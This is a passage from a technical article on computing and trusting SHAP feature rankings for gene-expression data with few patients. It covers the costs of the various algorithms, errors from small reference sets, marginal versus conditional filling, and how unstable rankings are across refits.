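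$$\frac{s!\,(p-s-1)!}{p!}+\frac{(s+1)!\,(p-s-2)!}{p!}=\frac{s!\,(p-s-2)!}{(p-1)!}.$$

Leaving out unused features also speeds up the calculation for black-box models, if we know which columns they use. If a neural network receives only 200 of the 7,129 leukemia probes, ten orderings take 7.2 million row predictions instead of 257 million. But when missing values are filled in from patients who share the known values, Filom and colleagues show that an unused feature can safely be left out only if it is statistically independent of the others.

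A boosted tree model, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, can use only a small part of a wide table. XGBoost's default settings require the patients in each leaf to have a total weight of at least 1. For a model that separates two diagnoses, a patient's weight is $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the current predicted probability, and this is at most 0.25. Each leaf therefore needs at least four patients, so 72 patients can fill at most 18 leaves. A tree with 18 leaves has 17 splits, so 100 trees can use at most 1,700 probes, or 24% of those in the leukemia data.

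The real number is usually much lower, because the weights shrink as the model becomes more confident. Once the model gives every patient's correct diagnosis a probability of 95%, each patient's weight is less than 0.05. A tree can then have at most three leaves, so it adds at most two genes.

The remaining genes all score zero, but they can still be relevant to the disease. Xiang and colleagues simulated 600 samples with 1,000 features, ten of which were related to the outcome. In a single XGBoost fit, at most 332 features had nonzero SHAP scores, and the feature with the strongest real effect scored zero.

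### Gradients for neural networks

Software for training neural networks can calculate the slope of the output with respect to every input in a single backward pass. Integrated Gradients averages these slopes along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the patient $x$ and multiplies each average by the change in that feature, which scores all the features at once:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+t(x-x')\bigr)\,dt.$$

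With 50 steps along the line, explaining the predictions for 72 patients takes 3,600 backward passes, whether the table has 70 features or 7,000. Each pass takes longer with more features because the network's first layer is larger.

Integrated Gradients scores add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the baseline's, as SHAP values do. In the two-gene model they equal the SHAP values, 0.25 and 0.45, but in other models the two can differ. If the output is $a^2b$ and both inputs go from 0 to 1, Integrated Gradients gives two-thirds to $a$ and one-third to $b$, while SHAP gives each a half. They differ because SHAP switches each feature from missing to known in one step, whereas Integrated Gradients changes all the features gradually and together.

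The choice of baseline can matter more than this difference. If the baseline is the average patient, a gene at its average level gets a score of zero, even if the model relies on it heavily. Chen and colleagues note that the criteria for choosing a baseline can be unclear and that a neutral one may not exist. GradientSHAP reduces dependence on any one baseline by averaging over many samples from the data, but it requires more passes.

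DeepSHAP is closer to the original question because it approximates SHAP values for a reference set. It compares the network's internal activity for a patient with its activity for a reference sample, then passes the differences back through the layers to the inputs. This takes about one backward pass per patient for each reference sample, so explaining 72 patients with 50 reference samples again takes about 3,600 passes.

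DeepSHAP is not always exact for networks built from linear and ReLU layers, even with a single fixed baseline, although Sarpong and Commey state that it is. (A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.) For example, when both inputs to the single ReLU unit $\max(0,\,2a+b-1)$ go from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 2, and the SHAP values are 1.5 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$. DeepSHAP's standard rule divides the rise in proportion to each input's effect on the sum inside the unit, which gives 1.33 and 0.67. Chen and colleagues also class DeepSHAP as biased, though they consider it useful.

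### Training a network to produce the explanations

FastSHAP trains a second neural network to output all $p$ scores for a patient in one pass. Training minimizes the same weighted misfit as KernelSHAP, but across many patients and coalitions at once, and doesn't need correct SHAP values to learn from. The best possible network would in theory output exact SHAP values, but in practice the scores are approximate, and Chen and colleagues point out that they vary between training runs.

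This approach is poorly suited to wide data. The network has to learn to map 7,129 inputs to 7,129 scores, and even a single linear layer would need 51 million weights. Training can use any number of coalitions, but they all come from the same few patients, so the network may fit those patients well and still give poor scores for new ones.

FastSHAP also fills in missing features based on the known ones, which requires another model trained on the same small sample. Its main advantage is that after one long training run, it can explain each prediction quickly. This saves time for a hospital that explains thousands of predictions a day, but with only 72 patients it is simpler to run KernelSHAP on each.

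### Scoring groups of genes

We can also save computation by revealing genes in groups, such as those in the same biological pathway. If we divide the leukemia probes into 100 groups, ten orderings take only 3.6 million row predictions. Each score then measures a group's contribution, which may be enough for a researcher interested in pathways, but it doesn't identify which gene in the group to test.

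The Owen value divides a group's score among its members. It is the same average as the Shapley value, except that it uses only the set $\Pi_G$ of orderings that keep each group together:

$$\phi_i^{\text{Owen}}=\frac{1}{|\Pi_G|}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi_G}\bigl[v(B_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(B_i^{\pi})\bigr].$$

(This is different from Owen's multilinear extension, the formula for the ordinary Shapley value that Liu and colleagues use.)

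We can make fewer predictions by scoring all the groups first and then computing Owen values only inside the most important ones. If each of the 100 groups has about 71 genes and we do this for five of them, ten orderings take about 16 million row predictions. The SHAP library's PartitionExplainer computes Owen values using a hierarchy of groups.

Owen values depend on how we group the features. Suppose a prediction rises by 0.6 as soon as any one of three genes is known. The Shapley value gives each gene 0.2. If we put genes A and B in one group and leave gene C on its own, each group gets 0.3, so A and B get 0.15 each while C gets 0.3. Gene C ranks first only because of the grouping. Another reason to group genes is that it can make rankings of correlated genes more stable.

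Some methods group the features before passing them to the model. *GOTabPFN* (Habib, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) arranges related features next to each other, compresses each stretch into one "meta-feature", and gives these to TabPFN-2.5. The method ranked first on all eight wide datasets in the paper's main test. SHAP then has far fewer features to score, but each one is a weighted sum of many genes. A meta-feature's score can be divided among its genes in proportion to their contributions to the sum, but this is exact only if the model responds to the meta-feature linearly.

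### Screening genes before training

If we keep only 500 of the leukemia probes before training, ten orderings require 18 million row predictions. Chen and colleagues recommend carefully filtering out features that hardly vary or that largely duplicate others.

Screening genes before training produces a different model, unlike dropping unused features afterward. SHAP can explain that model correctly, but its values don't show what a model trained on all the genes would have used. Ranking genes one at a time by their relation to the diagnosis is especially risky, because a gene that matters only in combination with another can look useless by itself. That gene would then be missing from the final list because of the screening rule, and SHAP could not recover it.

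For tree ensembles there is little reason to screen genes just to make SHAP faster, since TreeSHAP takes no longer with 7,129 genes than with 500 if the trees are the same size. Screening may still speed up training or improve predictions.

The table compares the main options, assuming the model is already trained.

| Model | Algorithm | How cost depends on $p$ | Are the scores exact SHAP values? |
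|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Closed formula | One multiplication per feature | Yes |
| Trees | TreeSHAP with a reference set | No dependence, apart from storing the scores | Yes, for that reference set |
| Trees | Path-dependent TreeSHAP | No dependence, apart from storing the scores | Only under its own rule for missing features, which depends on the tree's layout |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | Same number of passes, but a larger first layer | No, it answers a related question about one baseline |
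| Neural network | DeepSHAP | Same number of passes, but a larger first layer | No, they are approximate |
| Any | FastSHAP | One pass per patient, after costly training of a network with $p$ outputs | No, they are approximate |
| Any | Sampled orderings or KernelSHAP | Predictions grow at least in proportion to $p$ | No, but they approach the exact values with more sampling |
| Any | Sampled orderings of groups | Predictions grow with the number of groups | No, they estimate scores for groups |

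## Errors from a small reference set

Even exact SHAP values depend on which patients are in the reference set, and a study with 72 patients has few to choose from.

### How far off a reference mean can be

In a linear model, a gene's SHAP value is its coefficient times the patient's distance from the reference mean. If a gene has standard deviation $\sigma$ across patients, the mean of $|E|$ randomly chosen reference patients has a standard error of

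$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{|E|}}.$$

With 50 reference patients, the typical error in a gene's estimated average level is 0.14 standard deviations, and it shifts every patient's SHAP value for that gene by the same amount. For a patient whose level is one standard deviation above average, the typical error is 14% of the correct SHAP value. For a patient only 0.1 standard deviations above average, the SHAP value has the wrong sign about a quarter of the time.

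With thousands of genes, some reference means will also be far off by chance. If the means vary roughly normally, about three of the 7,129 leukemia probes will have a reference mean off by more than half a standard deviation.

Using all 72 patients reduces the standard error only to 0.12 standard deviations, and reducing it to 0.05 would take 400 patients. (This error doesn't affect researchers who only want a comparison with these 72, but most want to draw conclusions about leukemia patients in general.) Rerunning SHAP with different random sets of 50 understates the error because the sets overlap so much. The mean of 50 patients drawn from the 72 typically differs from the mean of all 72 by only 0.08 standard deviations.

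The global ranking is affected much less, at least in a linear model. The shift increases the magnitude of the SHAP value for some patients and decreases it for others, and most of this cancels in the average. For a gene with a bell-shaped distribution, a reference mean that is off by 0.14 standard deviations changes the global score by only about 1%. The choice of patients to explain matters more. With 50 patients, the same gene's global score has a standard error of about 11%.

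Interactions make SHAP values more sensitive to the choice of reference patients, because a reference patient's other genes change how much each gene contributes. In the two-gene model from earlier, if the four combinations of high and low are equally common, the correct SHAP values for a patient with both genes high are 0.16 for gene A and 0.26 for gene B. With ten random reference patients, SHAP would wrongly rank gene A above gene B about 17% of the time. With 50, it would do so about 2% of the time.

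### Tests with the model held fixed

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) ran the cleanest test in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*. They trained a neural network to predict deaths in intensive care from 21 variables, then explained it with DeepSHAP, which always gives the same values for a given reference set. They drew 100 random reference sets at each of several sizes. The variance of the SHAP values for age fell by 93% when the reference sets grew from 100 rows to 1,000.

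The rankings also became steadier with more reference rows. Yuan and colleagues split each ranking into quarters of about five variables. For each quarter, they divided the number of variables shared by two runs by the number that appeared in either. This ratio averaged 0.87 with 100 reference rows and 0.92 with 1,000. The top and bottom quarters were steadier than the middle two. The exact order of the variables was much less reproducible, even with 1,000 rows. Yuan and colleagues advise using as many reference rows as possible, up to the whole training set. Their smallest reference set was larger than the entire leukemia cohort.

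In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked at explanations for individual people in three datasets: census incomes (45,960 people and 8 features), German credit applications (988 and 16) and diabetes (392 and 8). They trained six kinds of model and explained them using KernelSHAP, with 50 reference rows for the diabetes data and 100 for the others.

To find where disagreements came from, they used two random seeds. One controlled model training, and the other controlled the explanation, including which reference rows KernelSHAP used and which coalitions it sampled. Changing only the second seed shows how much an explanation varies for the same model and person. This variation combines reference-set error with the sampling error covered earlier, though the sampling error is perhaps small for the two datasets with 8 features. Those have only 254 coalitions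 to sample, fewer than the SHAP library's default number, so at that setting only the reference rows would vary.

In one example, a model rejected a credit applicant with high confidence, and two runs of the explanation had none of their top three features in common. Across the datasets, the top three features often changed considerably even when the SHAP values barely moved. Hwang and colleagues present these results as plots without averages, so the effect is hard to summarize in a single number.

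The paper attributes the changes in feature ranking mostly to near-ties. In the credit data, one feature dominated and the next several had almost the same importance, so a small error was enough to reorder them. Confident predictions had SHAP values that varied less but were also smaller, so features still swapped places.

Some disagreement between runs is inevitable, so Hwang and colleagues compare it with a baseline from simulated rankings. The simulation starts from one central order $\pi_0$ and makes a ranking $\pi$ less likely the more pairs of features it reverses:

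$$P(\pi)\propto q^{\,d(\pi,\pi_0)},$$

where $d$ is the number of reversed pairs. With $q=0.4$, a ranking that reverses one pair is 40% as likely as the central order, and one that reverses two pairs is 16% as likely. The baseline is the average disagreement between two rankings simulated in this way. However, they settled on values of $q$ around 0.4 because these matched the variability they had observed. The baseline is therefore a useful yardstick, but it can't serve as an independent test of whether the disagreement is just noise. The two seeds do more to separate an unstable explanation from a real change in the model.

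Most of the disagreement on the income data came from the explanation, but on the two smaller datasets most of it came from retraining the model. Wide datasets have even fewer samples, so I expect the reference set to cause less disagreement than retraining there too, although a test with 16 features is weak evidence about data with 7,129.

### A more reassuring result, on very few features

In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) found that global feature rankings were already stable with 50 explained rows. They trained random forests on seven regression datasets and compared rankings based on 50, 100 or 300 rows with a ranking based on up to 600. With 50 rows, the top-five lists shared 92% to 100% of their features with the list from the larger sample, and the rank correlations were between 0.96 and 1.

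This doesn't contradict the other two studies, because Kim and colleagues varied the number of rows they explained, not the number of reference rows. They also looked at averages over many rows, which hide much of the variation in individual explanations.

The datasets also had few features. Two had only four and five usable features, so the top-five list contained every feature and the overlap had to be 100%. The other five were standard benchmarks with between seven and about a dozen features. If we pick five of eight features at random, twice, the two lists will share 62.5% on average. If we pick 15 of 7,129 probes at random, twice, they will share 0.2%. Agreement is therefore much harder on wide data, where thousands of genes also leave much smaller gaps between neighboring scores.

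### Marginal and conditional filling

Filling in missing values from a reference set is usually called marginal filling, and the results are also called interventional SHAP values. Conditional filling instead chooses values consistent with the known ones. According to *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025), the SHAP library mainly uses marginal filling, while the shapr package estimates SHAP values with conditional filling.

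Marginal filling can create very unrealistic patients. Suppose two genes have a correlation of 0.98. In real patients, the difference between their standardized levels has a standard deviation of 0.2. If one level comes from the patient and the other from an unrelated reference patient, the standard deviation is 1.41, seven times as large. The training data contains no patients like this, so it can't show whether the model's predictions for them are accurate. At a random point in a random ordering, a given pair of genes is split this way a third of the time, so nearly every composite in a wide dataset contains many such mismatches.

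Each kind has its uses. Chen and colleagues point out that marginal filling helps with debugging, because it gives no credit to features the model doesn't use, while the credit that conditional filling shares among correlated features can reveal that a model is relying on a characteristic indirectly.

The choice between marginal and conditional attributions can affect the ranking more than the number of reference rows does. When Kim and colleagues explained neural networks on five of their datasets, the marginal and conditional top-five lists shared only 52% to 70% of their features. On the California Housing data, which have eight features, the overlap was 68%, barely above the 62.5% expected from random lists. Some of this disagreement may be estimation error, since they used a Gaussian approximation to calculate the conditional version.

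### Why 72 patients cannot supply the correlations

Almost no real patients match the known values exactly, and even very loose matches run out as the number of known genes grows. If a reference patient only has to be on the same side of the median as our patient for each of six unrelated genes, about one of the 72 will qualify, and most coalitions contain thousands of known genes. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) explains that strict matching leaves too few samples and that loosening it brings back the unrealistic combinations.

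We can instead assume that the genes follow a multivariate normal distribution. The expected values of the missing genes are then

$$\mathbb{E}[x_{\bar S}\mid x_S]=\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S-\mu_S),$$

where $\mu$ contains the means, $\Sigma_{SS}$ the covariances among the known genes, and $\Sigma_{\bar S S}$ the covariances between the missing genes and the known ones. This is ordinary linear regression: it predicts each missing gene from all the known ones. The difficulty is the inverse, $\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$.

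The usual estimate of the covariance matrix from $n$ patients is

$$\hat\Sigma=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(x_k-\bar x)(x_k-\bar x)^{\top}.$$

When estimated from 72 patients, the covariance matrix of the 7,129 genes has rank at most 71. Each patient's deviation from the mean adds at most one independent direction of variation, and the last adds none because the deviations sum to zero. In the other 7,058 or more directions, the data appear not to vary at all.

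In the extreme case of a study with two patients, every pair of genes whose values differ between the patients looks perfectly correlated, because any two points lie on a straight line. Similarly, with 72 patients, 71 genes will typically appear to determine all the rest.

$\hat\Sigma_{SS}$ has no inverse once more than 71 genes are known, which is the case for 99% of the steps in a random ordering. Software can use a pseudo-inverse instead, but the result is useless. For a patient in the training data, the first 71 genes would typically reproduce all the others exactly, so the prediction would stop changing after that, and whichever genes happened to come first would get all the credit.

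The estimates become inaccurate well before we know 71 genes. Suppose we know 50 genes, none of them really related to a missing gene. A regression fitted to 72 patients will still show apparent relationships, and its squared error for a new patient will be 3.5 times that of using the missing gene's average.

If the model uses only ten genes, we can restrict the calculation to those ten and estimate their correlations reasonably well from 72 patients. But then the other 7,119 genes get none of the credit that conditional filling is meant to share with them.

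### Assumptions that make an estimate possible

Statisticians have two common ways to get an invertible matrix from so few samples. Shrinkage mixes the estimate with a simpler matrix $T$:

$$\hat\Sigma_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\hat\Sigma+\lambda T,\qquad 0<\lambda\le 1.$$

If $T$ contains each gene's variance and no correlations, any positive $\lambda$ makes the matrix invertible, provided every gene varies. Using this $T$ assumes that the real correlations are weaker than they look in the sample. That assumption is often sensible, because many large correlations among thousands of genes arise by chance, but the method weakens the real ones too. With $\lambda=0.3$, a correlation of 0.98 between two genes becomes 0.69. If one of them is two standard deviations above average, the expected value of the other falls from 1.96 standard deviations above average to 1.37. At $\lambda=1$ the method treats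 all the genes as unrelated, which brings back the unrealistic patients.

A factor model assumes that a few hidden influences, such as the mix of cell types in a sample, cause all the correlations:

$$\Sigma=\Lambda\Lambda^{\top}+\Psi,$$

where $\Lambda$ records how strongly each influence affects each gene, and $\Psi$ contains the variance particular to each gene. With five influences there are about 43,000 numbers to estimate, instead of 25 million. The cost is that the model ignores any other reason for two genes to move together. If a pair shares a regulator that affects few other genes, five broad influences will probably miss it.

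Both methods can be useful, but for most directions the answer depends only on the assumptions. A conditional ranking could be stable only because the same $\lambda$ was used each time.

### Advice for very small samples

Chen and colleagues generally prefer more flexible methods that train an additional neural network to fill in values or predict the model's average output, but those need data from far more than 72 patients. When there are very few samples, they suggest either making parametric assumptions, such as a normal distribution, or using marginal SHAP values. They also recommend reporting how an analysis filled in values and which reference set it used.

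Later tests mostly support this advice. Olsen and colleagues compared many ways of estimating conditional values and found that parametric methods were the most accurate when their assumptions were nearly correct. With only 100 training rows, marginal filling became relatively more accurate, even though the target was the conditional values. Marginal filling ignores the correlations between features, so it doesn't have to estimate them from so few rows.

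Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, repeated the comparison with TabPFN. They used it to predict the original model's output from the known features alone, without modeling how the features vary together. In most cases it was the most accurate method. In their main simulation, with 8 features and 1,000 training rows, methods that assumed normal or nearly normal data did best when the data were normal, but got notably worse when the data followed a Burr distribution. This weakness matters here because gene expression measurements are often skewed.

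Olsen and Christensen used datasets with few features so that they could evaluate every coalition. One of their methods gives TabPFN examples of every coalition at once, up to a limit of 50,000 rows. That allows 197 rows per coalition with 8 features, but less than one with 16. Sampling the coalitions would get around this limit, but TabPFN would still have to learn how thousands of genes are related from only 72 real patients. For the leukemia data, marginal filling with all 72 patients is the better default, and a conditional estimate is worth adding only to check how much the ranking depends on the choice between marginal and conditional filling.

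## How rankings change when the model is refitted on slightly different samples

Training on different patients changes the model itself, unlike switching SHAP's reference set, which changes only the explanation of a fixed model. Researchers measure this effect on wide data by refitting a model many times on random subsets of the same patients and comparing the feature rankings.

### Measuring agreement between rankings

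The simplest measure is the overlap ratio that Yuan and colleagues used, called Jaccard similarity. Here it compares only the top $k$ features in each ranking. If $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the two sets, it is

$$J=\frac{|A_k\cap B_k|}{|A_k\cup B_k|}.$$

If two top-20 lists share ten genes, half of each list matches, but their Jaccard similarity is 10/30, or 0.33, because together they contain 30 different genes. The 0.33 is easy to misread as the share of each list that matches.

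Two random lists of $k$ features, drawn from the same $p$ features, share $k^2/p$ on average. For top-20 lists from the 7,129 leukemia probes, the average is 0.06 genes, and about 95% of pairs share none. Almost any overlap is therefore better than chance, but a laboratory that plans to test all 20 genes needs a much larger overlap.

Jaccard similarity ignores the order within the lists. Average overlap takes it into account by comparing the top one, the top two and so on down to the top $k$:

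$$\text{AO}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{d=1}^{k}\frac{|A_d\cap B_d|}{d}.$$

The table compares a first list of genes, A, B and C, with three possible second lists. All three have the same Jaccard similarity to the first list, but average overlap is higher when the lists agree near the top.

| Second list | Overlap at depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Average overlap | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, D, B | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.72 | 0.5 |
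| B, A, D | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| D, A, B | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.39 | 0.5 |

For random rankings, the expected average overlap is $(k+1)/(2p)$. With top-10 lists, that is 0.0008 for the leukemia data but 0.42 for a dataset with 13 features. A score of 0.5 would therefore be far above chance on the leukemia data but only slightly above chance on the 13-feature dataset.

Rank correlations compare two rankings across all features. Kendall's tau takes the number of feature pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation between the features' ranks in the two rankings. Both are 1 for identical rankings and average 0 for random ones.

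On wide data, changes at the top of the list barely affect these correlations. If the top 15 leukemia probes swapped places with the next 15, Spearman's correlation would still be above 0.999999, even though the two top-15 lists would share no probes.

Ties can also make two rankings look more alike than they are. Suppose two boosted tree models each use 200 of the 7,129 probes, with none in common. In each model the other 6,929 probes all score zero, and many sorting functions leave tied items in their original column order. The two rankings would then have a Spearman correlation of about 0.89, only because most of the unused probes stay in that order.

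### Perfect predictions from different genes

Xiang and colleagues compared three train-test splits of the Golub leukemia data. All three models classified every test patient correctly, but the top three SHAP genes and the size of their scores varied between splits. The scores came from a tree-based explainer, so sampling more feature orderings would not have reduced this variation. Xiang and colleagues conclude that a single run is too unreliable for choosing which genes to test in an expensive experiment.

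The test sets are too small for the perfect scores to show that the models are perfect. A model that is right 95% of the time will classify every patient in a 22-patient test set correctly in about a third of splits.

The two leukemias differ in hundreds of genes, but a boosted tree model needs only a few of those genes to distinguish them. Moving a few patients between the training and test sets can therefore change which gene ranks first, especially when several of the genes are correlated.

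As with random reference sets, overlap between the training sets makes the rankings look more stable than they are. Two training sets of 50 drawn from the 72 patients share about 35 patients on average, while two separate studies would share none.

### A larger test of many methods

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) ran a much larger study, *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, with 13 classification and 13 regression datasets. They randomly split each dataset into 70% training and 30% test data, fitted the models and ranked the features, and repeated this 100 times. Their main results give the average overlap of the top ten features.

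The comparison included linear models, decision trees, random forests and XGBoost, with features ranked by each model's own coefficients or split scores. It also included small neural networks, explained with several methods, including Integrated Gradients. Permutation importance and SHAP were applied to several of these models.

Feature rankings were often unstable, and notably less stable than the predictions. Most methods did worse on datasets with many features, and no method was the most stable on every dataset. The table gives the reported results for three wide datasets and, for comparison, a narrow one. The chance levels come from the formula above.

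| Dataset | Samples | Features | Average overlap by chance | Reported average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 178 | 13 | 0.42 | About 0.9 for most methods |
| Riboflavin production | 71 | 4,088 | 0.001 | Almost 0 for neural network methods |
| PANCAN (tumor gene expression) | 761 | 13,244 | 0.0004 | 0.81 for logistic ridge regression |
| DNase (DNA sequencing) | Not listed | Not listed | Unknown | Over 0.9 for permutation importance with a random forest, below 0.3 for every other method |

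On the riboflavin data, which are closest in shape to the leukemia data, the neural networks failed at both prediction and ranking. Ridge regression did far better on PANCAN, although that dataset has three times as many features. One likely reason is that each PANCAN training set has over 500 samples, compared with about 50 for riboflavin. But sample size can't be the whole explanation, because ridge regression scored only 0.22 on DNase.

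The high score for permutation importance on DNase is odd, because the random forest's own importance scores were unstable on the same data. Tied scores might explain it. In a forest that uses many features, shuffling one column often changes no patient's predicted class, so that feature's importance is exactly zero. If nearly all the features tie at zero and the software keeps them in column order, the top ten will be the same columns every time. Gan and colleagues don't report how many features had nonzero scores, so it's unclear whether the method repeatedly found the same informative features or found almost none.

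Different methods also disagreed with one another on the same training data. In classification, the average overlap between two methods was mostly 0.2 to 0.3. A support vector machine and logistic ridge regression made the same prediction for 92% of test samples, but the average overlap of their top features was only 0.34.

### SHAP's own stability scores

SHAP and the neural network methods were the least stable on average, and Gan and colleagues judged SHAP unreliable on most classification datasets. Permutation importance was more stable. These results support Kolberg and colleagues' complaint about SHAP less strongly than they appear to.

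Gan and colleagues stopped any method that needed more than 12 hours for one repeat, so permutation importance and SHAP have no results on some of the datasets with many samples or features. SHAP's average therefore reflects narrower datasets more than wide ones. They could have avoided some of the missing results by explaining ridge regression with the formula for linear models, which would have taken milliseconds, instead of a general-purpose estimator.

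The way they combined SHAP values could be a bigger problem. They describe summing or averaging the values over the samples to get a global score, but don't mention taking absolute values first. If they kept the signs, positive and negative values would largely cancel. In a linear model explained relative to the training set's mean, each feature's SHAP values sum to exactly zero over the training set, so any differences between those sums would be rounding error. The study is therefore weak evidence about the usual global ranking, which averages absolute values.

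### Accuracy is a poor guide to stability

Gan and colleagues found that, within a dataset, the more accurate methods did not usually give more stable rankings. The relationship between accuracy and stability was statistically significant for only two classification datasets and two regression datasets. One of these four was riboflavin, where the neural network methods did badly on both measures.

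They also checked whether each method was more stable on the datasets where it was more accurate, and found no significant relationship for any method. However, this test could easily miss a moderate correlation, because with 13 datasets and a correction for testing 13 methods, only a correlation above about 0.74 would be significant. Accuracy and stability may well be somewhat related, but a high test score doesn't guarantee a stable ranking, as the Golub splits show.

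A model with a low test score can still rank features well. In *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data*, Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024) trained random forests and ranked the features by Gini importance, which measures how well splits on a feature separate the classes. They then made the models less accurate by removing either samples or features, and compared each new ranking with the original.

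Their clearest results come from synthetic data with 10,000 samples and 20 independent features, whose true importances were in the proportions 1, 2, 3, up to 20. Removing features, starting with the most important, left the order of the others mostly intact even when the ROC-AUC fell to between 0.6 and 0.7. Removing samples changed the ranking slowly while the ROC-AUC was above about 0.8, and quickly below that. A forest trained on ten samples had a ROC-AUC of 0.68 but could not reliably separate features with neighboring ranks. A forest trained on all the samples but only ten features had a lower ROC-AUC, 0.62, but ranked its features much better.

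Lee and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which every feature is either present or absent. To learn which of two features matters more, the training data must include samples that have one feature but not the other, and in which that difference decides the label. If the two importances differ by $\Delta$, as a share of the total, roughly $\Delta/4$ of samples are useful in one direction and $\Delta/4$ in the other. The chance that $n$ samples include at least one of each is approximately

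$$\left(1-e^{-n\Delta/4}\right)^2.$$

In the synthetic data, features with neighboring ranks differ by 1/210 of the total importance. The chance of having both kinds of sample is therefore 0.7% with 72 samples, 48% with 1,000, and nearly 100% with 10,000. These figures only illustrate the problem, because real forests can also learn from less decisive samples. Removing other features doesn't change the number of samples, $n$, so it does little harm in this model.

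Results on six real biomedical datasets, with 198 to 1,569 samples, were much less clear. Removing features disturbed the ranking less in three datasets and more in the other three. Only two differences were statistically significant, one in each direction. When features are correlated, removing one can change how much a model relies on the others, so the original ranking may no longer be the right comparison. After Lee and colleagues took out strongly correlated features, 16 of 20 comparisons shifted in favor of removing features.

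If this carries over to SHAP and wide data, which the study did not test, the reason for a model's low accuracy matters more than the accuracy. A model that predicts poorly because an important cause of the disease was not measured may still rank the measured genes sensibly, but one that predicts poorly because it was trained on only 72 patients probably ranks them poorly too.

### How many patients a reproducible gene list needs

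Cancer researchers ran into unstable gene lists long before SHAP existed. In the early 2000s, several groups published lists of genes related to breast cancer survival, and the lists hardly overlapped. One had 456 genes and another 231, but only 17 were on both.

The groups had used different patients, equipment and statistics, any of which could have been the cause. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues, in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, ruled out most of these explanations by applying one method to one dataset, with 96 patients and 5,852 genes. For each of ten random training sets of 77 patients, they ranked the genes by how strongly their activity correlated with whether the cancer spread within five years, and kept the top 70.

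Any two of these training sets had at least 58 patients in common, yet their top-70 lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. The overlap fell to 12.2 genes with bootstrapping, which imitates separate groups of patients more closely by drawing patients at random and allowing the same patient to appear more than once. Chance would give an overlap of 0.8, so the lists contained real information about this dataset. But two bootstrap samples share about 30 patients, so the overlap between two separate studies would probably be smaller.

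The team gives three reasons for the instability. First, many genes were related to the outcome, with 1,234 passing a test designed to let through about 10% false positives. Second, these genes' correlations with the outcome differed only slightly. Third, the correlations varied widely between groups of patients, with a typical error of about 0.1 for 77 patients, while the top genes had correlations of only 0.3 to 0.5. A gene ranked around 1,000th could sometimes reach the top 70.

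With the original training set, seven other groups of 70 lower-ranked genes predicted as well as the top 70. One of these groups consisted of the genes ranked 701 to 770.

Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, estimated that breast cancer studies would need several thousand patients for two lists to share half their genes.

A simplified calculation shows why the number is so large. Suppose the genes' true correlations with the outcome follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation $\tau$. A study of $n$ patients measures each one with a random error of roughly $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. Across all the genes, the measurements from two separate studies then have a correlation of

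$$r=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+1/(n-3)}.$$

The table assumes a standard deviation of 0.06 and top-70 lists from 5,852 genes.

| Patients in each study | Correlation between the studies' measurements | Share of the top 70 in common |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.20 | 2% |
| 600 | 0.68 | 22% |
| 2,300 | 0.89 | 50% |

With 600 patients, the two studies find broadly the same genes related to the outcome, but most of the top 70 still differ. Genes reach the top of a list partly because random errors raised their scores, and errors in the next study won't raise them as much.

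Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, tested the prediction on real data by pooling eight breast cancer datasets, with 1,372 patients in total. For each sample size, he drew 200 random samples and listed the 100 genes most strongly related to survival in each sample. The lists shared an average of 1.33% of their genes at 100 patients and 16.56% at 600. Kim considers this a good match for the earlier prediction of 20% overlap at 500 to 800 patients. The true overlap between separate studies is probably lower, because two samples of 600 drawn from the same 1,372 people share about 260 patients.

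These lists come from testing genes one at a time, so the numbers of patients needed for a stable list don't apply directly to SHAP rankings. Those numbers also depend on how strong the signal is. Telling the two leukemias apart is much easier than predicting whether a breast cancer will spread, so a stable list for the leukemias should need fewer patients. For a harder question, such as which patients with AML will respond to chemotherapy, the breast cancer figures may be a better guide.

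### Genes that keep coming back

A feature list that changes between refits can still include some features that are selected consistently. Zhao and Lu (2026), in *A transparent 13-gene transcriptomic candidate signature for cervical neoplastic spectrum*, reanalyzed 200 tissue samples to find genes that distinguish cervical cancer and its precursors from normal tissue. The differential expression analysis covered 10,783 genes. They then repeated the classifier's gene selection and training on 50 different training sets of 160 samples each.

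The 50 classifiers each used between 8 and 15 genes. Five genes were in all of them, which is encouraging for data with over 50 features per sample. The other eight genes in the final 13-gene model were in 38% to 98% of the classifiers. These percentages may somewhat overstate how stable the selection is, because an earlier step had adjusted all 200 samples together to remove differences between laboratories, and any two training sets shared at least 120 samples.

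Zhao and Lu calculated SHAP values only for the final model, so they did not test the stability of the SHAP ranking itself. But the selection frequencies show which of its genes to be wary of:

| Gene | SHAP rank in the final model | Share of the 50 refits that used the gene |
|---|---|---|
| *SMPD2* | 1 | 100% |
| *VEGFA* | 2 | 100% |
| *EED* | 3 | 100% |
| *AKR1B1* | 4 | 100% |
| *HEXA* | 5 | 38% |
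| *FMO3* | 9 | 100% |

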